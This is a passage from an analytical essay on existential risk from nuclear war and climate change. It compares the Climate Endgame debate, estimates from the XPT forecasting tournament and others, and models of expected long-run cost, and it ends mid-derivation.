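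The margin is much smaller for the loss of low clouds. If half of that CO2 stayed in the air, the concentration would be about 1,100 ppm, not far below the 1,200 to 1,300 ppm at which the clouds broke up in simulations. The hotter world after such a breakup would last for millennia, and Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die in it. He relies on emissions never getting that high, and finds it hard to describe a plausible future in which they do.

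According to Baum, Ord noted that some coasts and highlands would stay cool enough for people even after 20 °C of warming. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that 7 to 10 °C would do enormous harm in the tropics, but that it was hard to see how it could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. His reasons, quoted in Schliesser's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), were that farmers could adapt, temperate regions would suffer less, and frozen land would thaw. His best guess was that crops would survive in most regions even at 15 °C. The critic Émile Torres, quoted in *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022), calls this attitude insouciant.

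These judgements are not independent, because the website for MacAskill's book hosts Halstead's report, and MacAskill advised Rodriguez on the project that included her study.

Kemp objects that Ord and MacAskill replaced a hard question with an easier one. Ord asked whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether it would end large-scale farming. People might still die out even if some places stayed habitable, because they would have to reach those places, grow food there and avoid destroying each other on the way.

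Kemp is right that we cannot estimate the probability of extinction from habitability alone, though a habitable Earth does rule out the simplest ways everyone could die. Baum shows that the same test would also rule out extinction from nuclear winter, because people could in principle survive 35 °C of cooling with heated buildings and food grown without sunlight. Anyone who dismisses warming because survival would be possible should dismiss nuclear winter too. It is more useful to compare how many people would manage to adapt and how quickly they would have to do it.

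The fossil record leaves some room for disagreement. Halstead points out that global temperatures have been more than 17 °C higher than now on several occasions, and that hot periods and rapid warmings coincided with ecological disaster before 145 million years ago but not since. He discusses a theory that the older disasters depended on geographic and ecological conditions that no longer exist. According to a 2021 analysis that Kemp cites, 5.2 °C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction. Humans could survive one because they can move, store food and irrigate, but it would remove some of the wild food and pollinators that a struggling society might depend on.

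### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

Kemp and colleagues did not estimate the chance of extinction in *Climate Endgame*. They argued that scientists had barely studied whether warming could cause it, and gave four reasons to look:

- Climate change played a part in the fall of past societies and in mass extinctions.
- It could trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- Many smaller stresses could combine until several systems failed at once.
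- It could leave the world unable to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war.

The paper's strongest numbers concern food and heat. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. By about 2070, some 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, up from 30 million today. Many of these places are in politically fragile states.

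Losses like these would make famine and migration much more likely. But they fall far short of extinction, and the paper does not describe how they could lead to it.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study such futures but denied that researchers had neglected them. In the impacts chapters of recent IPCC reports, about half of the scenario mentions were of the two hottest emissions scenarios, which many researchers now think implausible. Burgess et al. also considered the scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people implausible, because it assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy. Under what they considered a realistic high-end scenario, warming would be 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100 and would cost 2–15% of world output, while most countries would still become much richer.

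They worried about overstatement as well. Forecasts of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that counting mentions of hot scenarios does not measure research on catastrophe. High temperatures could still come from a stronger climate response or from emissions that continue after 2100. They also objected that their critics had equated catastrophe with high warming, although a fragile society might fail at a lower temperature.

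One illustration splits the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. If each layer has a 99% chance of a non-catastrophic outcome, the chance that all five go well is 0.99^5, or about 95%, leaving about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

That sum is correct only if a failure in any one layer is enough. High emissions do little harm unless the climate responds, and a fragile society collapses only if something disrupts it. If all five layers had to fail together, and each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the result would be 1 in 10 billion. Neither assumption is realistic, and the 99% figure is only an illustration, so the 5% should not be used as an estimate.

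Events have supported the critics on emissions. Hausfather's medium scenario reaches 2.9 °C in 2100, about the warming that Kemp's group had used for 2070, so many fewer people are likely to face such heat by 2070. Kemp's group have the stronger argument about neglect, because a scenario can appear in thousands of papers without anyone asking how a crop failure would spread through governments and markets. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins take a similar middle view, arguing that the narrower range for climate sensitivity makes the worst outcomes less likely but that scientists have not ruled out some of the extreme ones.

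Other replies disputed the science less. Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*, said the paper had overlooked decades of research on disasters and accidents. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, supported the research but feared it could discourage action by making climate change seem hopeless.

### Warming as a cause of war

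Many people who accept that warming will not kill everyone directly still fear that it will start a war that could. Most of the evidence is about civil wars, because wars between states have become rare. According to Halstead, scholars agree that climate has so far mattered much less to civil war than poverty and weak government have, but they disagree strongly about its future role. Even in the best-known case, Syria, researchers dispute whether drought helped start the war.

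The most likely way for warming to cause a war between states is by damaging harvests, which sets off civil conflict that then spills across borders. Countries in civil conflict are more likely to get into military disputes with others, which is some evidence for the last step. This sequence is most believable for India and Pakistan, or India and China. Halstead finds it hard to see how climate change could be an important cause of war between the United States and Russia, whose arsenals could produce the most soot.

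Warming might also make ordinary crises more likely to escalate by leaving governments weaker and more suspicious of each other, even if crises became no more frequent. This is harder to test, because nuclear crises are few and governments keep many of the details secret.

Suppose that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century is 10% and that warming raises it to 11%. Even if every such war produced 150 Tg of soot, the extra percentage point would add an extinction risk of only 1 in a million, based on Oman's upper figure. For the extra point to add a risk of 1 in 1,000, a nuclear war would need a 10% chance of ending in extinction or permanent collapse.

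Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe from warming is around 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. He warns that his model covers questions on which almost no research exists.

### Collapse without recovery

The philosopher Nick Beckstead guessed in 2015 that recovery from a global catastrophe was significantly more likely than not, but he thought nobody could be confident of it. Nobody fully understands why science and wealth grew, and no past event has killed a large share of the world's population in a modern economy. He compared humanity to a sapling that loses 40% of its branches while in the care of someone who has never grown a tree. The sapling may well survive, but its owner cannot know how the loss will affect its eventual height.

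Many states and empires have collapsed, often during droughts, yet other societies carried on or took their place. Kemp describes the Maya city of Caracol, which came through one drought with little trouble but fell into a lasting crisis during a similar one, when war and inequality had already weakened it. The example suggests that the condition of a society matters as much as the shock. But Caracol had neighbours, whereas a worldwide collapse would leave no healthy society to offer help or serve as a model.

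Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so survivors could probably return to it. Industrialisation began only once and then spread, so it is less clear that they could repeat it. It also ran on coal that people could dig with simple tools, and much of that coal is gone. The survivors in Kemp's scenario fail to rebuild partly for this reason. MacAskill gives the loss of this coal as one reason to stop burning fossil fuels, an argument that Clover (2022), in *William MacAskill*, expects many readers to find absurd or too abstract. Survivors would have advantages that the first industrial societies lacked, such as books, scrap metal and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible. Whether these would make up for scarcer coal is a matter of judgement.

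A recovered civilisation might also be worse than the one before it. According to the New Zealand critique, technology and wealth are more likely to return than democracy or the abolition of slavery. A permanent loss of this kind would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, though not extinction.

A slow recovery would add to the risk of extinction, because people without modern science would face natural hazards much as their ancestors did. The fossil record of our closest relatives implies a natural extinction rate of about 1 in 900,000 a year. Over a recovery of 1,000 years, that comes to a risk of about 1 in 900, roughly 11 times Oman's upper figure for the winter itself. The fossil rate may be too high for humans, but if a nuclear war did cause a long worldwide collapse, the risk of extinction could easily be greater in the centuries afterwards than during the winter.

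### Disasters that follow one another

Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. For example, a rich country can keep out a rising sea with walls for as long as it can pay for repairs, but the same sea level becomes a disaster if a war destroys its economy. Halstead, who disagrees with Kemp about most of the numbers, accepts this point. CO2 will stay above natural levels for hundreds of thousands of years, and the sea could rise by 10 metres over the next 10,000 years, so anyone rebuilding would face a less hospitable climate.

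Two unrelated disasters are unlikely to arrive close together. An eruption of magnitude 7 or more happens on average once every 625 to 2,700 years, so the chance of one in the ten years after a nuclear war is 0.4–1.6%. One disaster is likely to follow another when the first causes the second, as when a war destroys the hospitals that would have contained an epidemic.

Schliesser thinks that MacAskill misses such links. MacAskill puts the chance of a breakdown in international cooperation and the chance of long technological stagnation at about 1 in 3 each, and Schliesser objects that he treats them as independent when a world war could bring both. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 9 and the chance of at least one is 5 in 9. If they always happen together, each of these chances is 1 in 3. Ignoring links between risks therefore understates the chance of the worst outcomes,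 on which extinction depends, and overstates how often something goes wrong.

Researchers have described these links better than they have measured them. Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) that damage from even a limited nuclear exchange could spread through food, water, power and finance far beyond the blast zones. He draws on earlier work on systemic risk and the collapse of civilisations. The shocks of the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic did spread in this way, but governments and firms adapted within months, and neither event came close to ending civilisation.

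### A nuclear winter in a damaged world

In Kemp's extinction scenario, survivors of a nuclear winter find that overuse and acidification have already depleted the sea. This challenges Oman's estimate, because he expected survivors to live mainly by fishing. Wild catches now supply about 0.5% of the world's calories, enough for roughly 40 million people. If warming, acidification and the winter together cut the catch by 90%, the rest could still feed 4 million, provided they had boats and could reach the fish. Damage to the sea could therefore greatly reduce the number of survivors without coming close to killing them all.

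In a world already 3 °C hotter, a nuclear winter with the same amount of soot would be less cold than it would be today, which might spare some crops in cold regions. But farmers would have moved to crops and places suited to the heat, so they would have the wrong seed for the cold. When the soot cleared, the heat would return within years.

The return would be far more violent if the war had also ended a programme of stratospheric spraying, as in Kemp's scenario. That scenario requires the spraying, the war, an escaped virus and then a failure to rebuild. Each step is possible, but the whole sequence is much less likely than any one step. Many other sequences could also end in extinction, and nobody has a reliable way to list them all or add up their chances.

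## What experts and forecasters estimate

Researchers cannot work out the chance of a nuclear war, or the chance that one would end in extinction, from past cases, so they ask people for estimates, a method called elicitation. Some estimates are one scholar's personal judgement after years of study, and others come from surveys of dozens of people. Estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear war range from about 1 in 100 a century to less than 1 in a billion.

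### Ord's table and two earlier sets of estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within about a century. He put nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. For natural hazards he estimated 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcanic eruption, 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet, and 1 in a billion for a stellar explosion. His total for all threats was 1 in 6, of which nuclear war and climate change together make up just over 1%. Most of the rest comes from AI (1 in 10), engineered pandemics (1 in 30) and unforeseen human-made risks (1 in 30).

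Ord asked readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird (2020), who collected such estimates in a database, argued in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that this range is surprisingly narrow. He thought the order of magnitude itself might remain uncertain even after years of research.

Ord had good evidence for the natural figures, because humanity's survival record limits the total and telescope surveys have lowered the estimated risk from asteroids. He had much less evidence for climate change. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said he had hoped to rule out a runaway greenhouse. A paper in *Nature* concluded that no amount of CO2 could cause one, but he thought a single paper gave only limited assurance. Some models suggested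 that a moist greenhouse, with about 40 °C of warming, might be possible. He thought probably neither would happen.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the mechanisms Ord reviewed do not support a climate risk as high as Ord's 1 in 1,000. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk, about 1 in 100,000, is a hundred times lower. Ord's figure is easier to defend as an allowance for mistakes in the science. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that scientists have missed a severe mechanism, and a 1 in 10 chance that it would destroy humanity's future, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, but nobody has evidence for either number.

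Ord also thought climate change mattered somewhat more as an indirect risk. He guessed that total existential risk over a century would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower if climate change were not a problem.

Few people had published such estimates before Ord. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the answers of people at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. Their median estimate of the chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people by 2100 was 30%, compared with 10% for at least a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. The median for extinction from all causes was 19%. Climate change and asteroids were not on the list, although some respondents wrote them in. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and that several biases had probably affected the results. People who attend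 a conference on catastrophes may also worry about them more than most scholars do.

Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave much lower figures in a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. They estimated the chance, over 100 years, that a threat would kill everyone or cause a collapse with no recovery. The table compares these estimates with medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, a report on a 2022 forecasting tournament.

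| Who | Outcome | By | Nuclear war | Climate change | Natural hazards except disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2115 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 600,000 |
| Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 1 in 100 | Not asked | Not asked |
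| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 1 in 1,400 | Not asked | 1 in 23,000 |
| Tournament nuclear experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 1 in 180 | Not asked | – |

The estimates for nuclear war differ by a factor of 200, but the ratios between threats differ less. Ord rated nuclear war 10 times as dangerous as these natural hazards, the superforecasters 17 times, and Pamlin and Armstrong about 30 times. This agreement gives the ranking some support, but less than it appears to, because many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures, as Aird points out.

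Ord put the risk from asteroids at 1 in a million, close to Pamlin and Armstrong's 1 in 770,000. Their estimates for supervolcanoes differ by a factor of about 300, and nobody knows how large an eruption would have to be to end civilisation.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament, known as the XPT, ran from June to October with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, mainly on particular threats such as nuclear weapons, AI and disease.

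The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, and later each superforecaster group merged with an expert group to debate the questions again. Finally, everyone submitted an individual forecast.

The organisers could not pay people for accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

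A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The last column divides the extinction median by the catastrophe median, which roughly shows how likely the forecasters thought extinction would be if the catastrophe happened.

| Threat and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction, given catastrophe |
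|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 1 in 15 |
| Natural hazards except disease, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 1 in 12 |
| Natural disease, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |
| Engineered disease, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
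| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| All causes, superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 1 in 9 |
| All causes, experts | 20% | 6% | 1 in 3 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 80 times as likely as natural hazards to cause a catastrophe by 2100. But the question about natural hazards left out disease, which the organisers covered in a separate survey after the tournament. With natural disease included, nuclear weapons are estimated to be only about four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity and about 12 times as likely to cause extinction.

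The nuclear experts' median estimate for catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction was seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this may mean that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. One team noted that people who had campaigned for arms control seemed to have done most of the research, but could not tell whether the campaigning had shaped the results or the results had led to the campaigning.

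Both groups put the chance of extinction far above Oman's estimate of at most 1 in 10,000 for a 150 Tg winter. The nuclear experts' figures imply a chance nearly 700 times higher, for an event that could be much less severe. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate of this chance, but the error is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The tournament had no question about climate change as a cause of catastrophe or extinction. Its climate questions covered global temperature and clean technology, such as the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Participants may have included climate change in their estimates for all causes, though. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other natural hazards add up to 0.47%, while their median for all causes was 1%. The difference of about half a percentage point would cover climate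 change, combinations of threats and any threats not listed. Medians from separate questions need not add up, so the difference is not an estimate for climate change, but it is large enough to include a figure as high as Ord's.

### Who took part, and how well they forecast

The expert figures come from a small and unusual group. Only 13 nuclear experts answered the questions about nuclear catastrophe. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction as a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

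Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion between experts and forecasters did not materially shift either group's views, although the organisers paid people to share their best arguments. People who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others, so a forecast about nuclear extinction may partly reflect how pessimistic a person is in general.

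By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were more accurate than the public, but no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing changes or that present trends continue. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to prefer group medians for short-range questions.

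Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take CO2 from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had expected.

The organisers also tested whether short-range accuracy could show whose long-range forecasts to trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so participants' accuracy so far gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.074% to the nuclear experts' 0.55%. More questions will have answers in 2030.

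Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Skill at predicting others' forecasts may be a sign of good judgement, but superforecasters did better at it only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Many of them have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

### The yearly chance of nuclear war

Estimates of the chance of nuclear war vary less than estimates of the chance of extinction. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. They also compiled results from several earlier surveys. The 2022 figure for a full-scale war comes from *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on a separate forecasting project.

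| Forecasters | Event | Chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 29% by 2047 | 0.7% |
| Forecasters, 2022 | A full-scale nuclear war begins | 0.35% in 2022 | 0.35% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | More deaths than in the Second World War | 5% in 25 years | 0.2% |
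| 13 XPT nuclear experts, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| 88 XPT superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |

(For the 2015 survey, Williams and colleagues also list a chance of 6.8% by 2030, or 0.45% a year, which does not match the median they report in their text.)

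Much of the range comes from which event is being estimated, since a single nuclear attack is far more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. The experts likewise put the yearly probability of a war killing 10 million people at about twice that of one killing 800 million, which would mean that about half of the wars that killed 10 million would also kill 800 million.

The superforecasters' answers are less consistent. In 2022, one group put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1.83%. In 2024, another group put the chance that they would kill more than 10 million people by 2045 at 1%. Any event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills more than 10 million people, so the second estimate should be at least as high as the first over the same period, and the five extra years do not explain the difference. The second group may have seen less danger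 than the first did in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. The estimates may also depend as much on who is in the group as on which question they are asked.

At 0.05% a year, the chance of at least one such war in 100 years is 5%, and at 0.25% it is 22%. The Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* gives an early figure of 0.092% a year from the 2024 survey, which comes to about 9% over 100 years.

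Many forecasters reached these numbers by starting from a base rate, meaning how often the event has happened before. XPT participants who counted only events that met the organisers' definition of a catastrophe got a rate of zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years, which gives 1.3% or 2.6% a year. One team noted that the choice of what to count could change the result by a factor of ten or more.

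Others counted near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis and false alarms, and estimated the chance that each could have led to war. Ten near misses in 77 years, each with a 5% chance, would imply a risk of about 0.65% a year. But people disagree about what counts as a near miss, governments may have kept some incidents secret, and the 5% is a guess. Participants who gave near misses more weight tended to forecast a higher risk.

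The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is modest evidence against the highest estimate, a yearly rate of 2.2%, but barely helps in choosing between the two lower ones, 0.05% and 0.25%. The chance of 80 years without a nuclear war is 17% at a yearly rate of 2.2%, 82% at 0.25% and 96% at 0.05%.

The median participant in the 2024 survey thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Experts thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double that risk, and they gave such an invasion a 25% chance by 2030.

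### Breaking a war into steps

A forecaster can also divide a nuclear war into stages and multiply the chances of moving from each to the next. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in 2024 where 36 experts and skilled forecasters tried this for imagined crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began in 2029 with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would escalate through five further stages: another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

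In one China scenario, the participants' probability estimates for the final stage differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis started again every second, one participant's figures would imply a wait of about 11 seconds before an all-out war, while another's would imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Some of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for the last stage, while someone who gives each a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement at each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement at the end.

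The participants also disagreed about how a crisis would escalate. On average, each participant's estimates implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would follow one particular route through the stages, but in every scenario the participants favoured at least five different routes. Nuclear specialists gave neither higher nor lower estimates than other participants. The workshops are poor evidence about the size of the risk, since each estimate depended on a chain of judgements that other well-informed people rejected.

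### An estimate a million times lower

Ord's 1 in 1,000 a century is about 1 in 100,000 a year. An analyst who thinks such figures far too high multiplied three numbers instead:

- The yearly chance of nuclear war, about 1%.
- The chance that such a war would cut world food production below about 1,900 kilocalories per person per day in the worst year, roughly 0.06%.
- The chance that everyone would die after such a famine, 1 in a million.

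The result is about 6 × 10^-12 a year, or 1 in 170 billion, which is 1.7 million times lower than Ord's figure. If the yearly chance of war is 1% in both cases, Ord's estimate implies that 1 nuclear war in 1,000 would destroy humanity's future, and the lower one implies 1 in 1.7 billion.

The 1 in a million estimate has the weakest support. The analyst derived it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a yearly chance of extinction of 1 in a million. Critics object that this is the risk to a mammal in ordinary times, and that if it also applied to humans in ordinary times, a nuclear war would add no risk. The analyst replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that a severe famine would make them about as vulnerable as a typical species.

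That reply does not justify the number, because a species that has just lost most of its food is in far more danger than a typical one, and the danger would last for more than one year. Replacing the 1 in a million with 1 in 100 raises the estimate to 6 × 10^-8 a year. This is still about 170 times below Ord's figure, so the low estimate also depends on severe famines being rare.

The analyst also fitted 111 statistical models to deaths in past wars and estimated an even lower risk of extinction from war, about 6 × 10^-14 a year. But no past war has killed more than a few per cent of humanity, and only one involved nuclear weapons, so these models are weak evidence about a war that could stop harvests around the world.

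Like Oman's estimate, a figure this low is sensitive to a small chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Anyone who gives Ord's figure even a 1% chance of being right has to accept an average risk of at least 1 in 10 million a year, about 17,000 times the analyst's result. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks overlooked this kind of error in models that gave negligible odds to the mortgage defaults that followed.

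The analyst answered that doubt about a model does not always mean the true risk is higher. People who do not know how a lottery works may guess that a ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning when the true chance is 1 in 100 million. But nobody understands the aftermath of a nuclear war as well as lottery organisers know how many tickets they have sold.

The two estimates also measure different things. Ord's covers permanent collapse and lasting tyranny as well as extinction. Some people who think his nuclear figure is too high as an estimate of extinction risk still expect a nuclear war to do lasting harm. It could end cooperation between countries, release stocks of biological weapons or leave a dictatorship in control of the world. The risk of extinction by famine could be very low while the risk of these other lasting harms is much higher.

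### How much weight the estimates can bear

People's estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on the format of the question. In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, people who estimated the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave figures about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the organisers had not tested this.

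Natural hazards provide a rough check on the forecasts because there is some independent evidence about them. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural hazards other than disease at 0.0043% by 2100, ten times the combined chance of a flood basalt, a ten-kilometre asteroid or a nearby stellar explosion in that time. Unknown hazards or supervolcanoes could account for the difference, though volcanologists doubt that supervolcanoes could. The forecasters may also have overstated a very small risk, in which case they may have done the same for nuclear war.

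No realistic test could show whose extinction estimate is right, because telling a risk of 1 in 1,400 from one of 1 in 180 would require observing hundreds of comparable centuries. Forecasters have not shown much long-range skill even on easier questions. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) tested forecasts from 1988 and 1997 only on changes in national borders and in which countries had nuclear weapons, because these change slowly enough to give forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them.

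Estimates from experts and forecasters are more useful for the chance of nuclear war than for the chance that such a war would cause extinction. Most estimates of the chance of war lie between 0.05% and 0.7% a year, and forecasters can draw on crises, alerts and conventional wars to make them. Estimates of extinction after a war add little to the evidence on food, refuges and recovery, because the forecasters had to rely on the same evidence and disagreed about what it meant.

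The risk estimate drawn from the tournament's extinction forecasts depends heavily on how they are combined. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the participants' forecasts for nuclear extinction into yearly risks. The 95th percentile is nearly 6,000 times the 5th, even after excluding the ten people who answered zero. The median forecast is a risk of about 0.1% by 2100, while the mean is a risk of about 1.6% per year.

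The mean is the right average for an expected cost if every forecaster is equally likely to be correct. But a single participant, whose forecast amounts to a 50% chance of nuclear extinction by 2100, accounts for more than a quarter of that mean. The median is not sensitive to one extreme answer, but it doesn't reflect how much higher the risk would be if the more worried forecasters were right.

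## Calculations of the expected long-run cost

### A comparison with illustrative numbers

The numbers in the cost formula here are illustrative. They come mostly from Ord's table, the famine studies and the survival record, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years, about 100 million people are born each year, or 10 billion per century. The record of the genus *Homo* suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, so we assume a future of 870,000 years, which would hold about 87 trillion people.

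Ord estimates a 1 in 1,000 risk from nuclear war within about a century, and the same from climate change, which gives an expected loss of 87 billion lives for each. His estimate for asteroids and comets is 1 in a million, which gives an expected loss of 87 million lives.

The deaths in the event itself are a small part of the long-run cost. If a nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century and would starve 1.7 billion people, as a typical American–Russian war might, the expected toll is 170 million deaths, about 0.2% of the long-run cost.

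This result depends heavily on the inputs. If total existential risk stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 in every century, humanity would last six centuries on average, counting the one in which it ended. The future would then hold 60 billion people, and the extinction part of the cost of nuclear war would fall from 87 billion lives to 60 million.

A discount rate of 1% a year has an even larger effect. Each year's 100 million births count for 1% less than the previous year's, so an endless series of them adds up to 100 million / 0.01, or 10 billion lives. The expected loss from extinction is then 10 million lives, and the 170 million expected deaths in the war are 17 times as large.

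Oman put the odds of extinction after a nuclear winter caused by 150 Tg of soot at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Even if every nuclear war produced that much soot, a 10% chance of war would imply an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower than Ord's figure.

| Inputs for nuclear war | Extinction part of the cost, in lives | Expected deaths in the war |
|---|---|---|
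| Ord's risk, 870,000-year future | 87 billion | 170 million |
| Ord's risk, total risk stays at 1 in 6 per century | 60 million | 170 million |
| Ord's risk, 1% discount rate | 10 million | 170 million |
| Oman's odds, 870,000-year future | 87 million to 870 million | 170 million |
| Oman's odds, total risk stays at 1 in 6 per century | 60,000 to 600,000 | 170 million |

With Ord's estimate of the risk, the expected loss from extinction exceeds the deaths in the war if the future would otherwise hold more than 170 billion people, which is 17 centuries at today's population. With Oman's upper figure, the future would have to last more than 1,700 centuries at that population.

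### Natural risk counts twice

Natural hazards compete with nuclear war and warming for attention, but they also limit how much either of those can destroy. If the natural extinction rate is μ per year, humanity would last 1/μ years on average without human-made threats. A human-made threat with a chance p of causing extinction therefore costs

p × 100 million / μ lives

All natural hazards together have a chance of about 100μ of causing extinction this century, where μ is their combined annual extinction rate. Extinction would mean the loss of an expected 100 million / μ future lives, so the expected long-run cost is 100μ × 100 million / μ, or 10 billion lives. Because μ cancels out, the cost is one century's worth of people however likely natural extinction is.

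If the true natural extinction rate were a tenth of the genus-wide bound, the expected cost of natural hazards would still be 10 billion lives, but that of Ord's 1-in-1,000 nuclear risk would rise from 87 billion to 870 billion. A lower natural rate therefore makes nuclear war and climate change more important, because humanity would have a longer expected future to lose.

### Why constant risk limits the gain

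The same cancellation works for risk of any kind. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. (The sum gives no credit for the century in which humanity dies out, so a risk of 1 in 6 gives five centuries here and six in the comparison above.)

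Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which add up to v/r. The gain is

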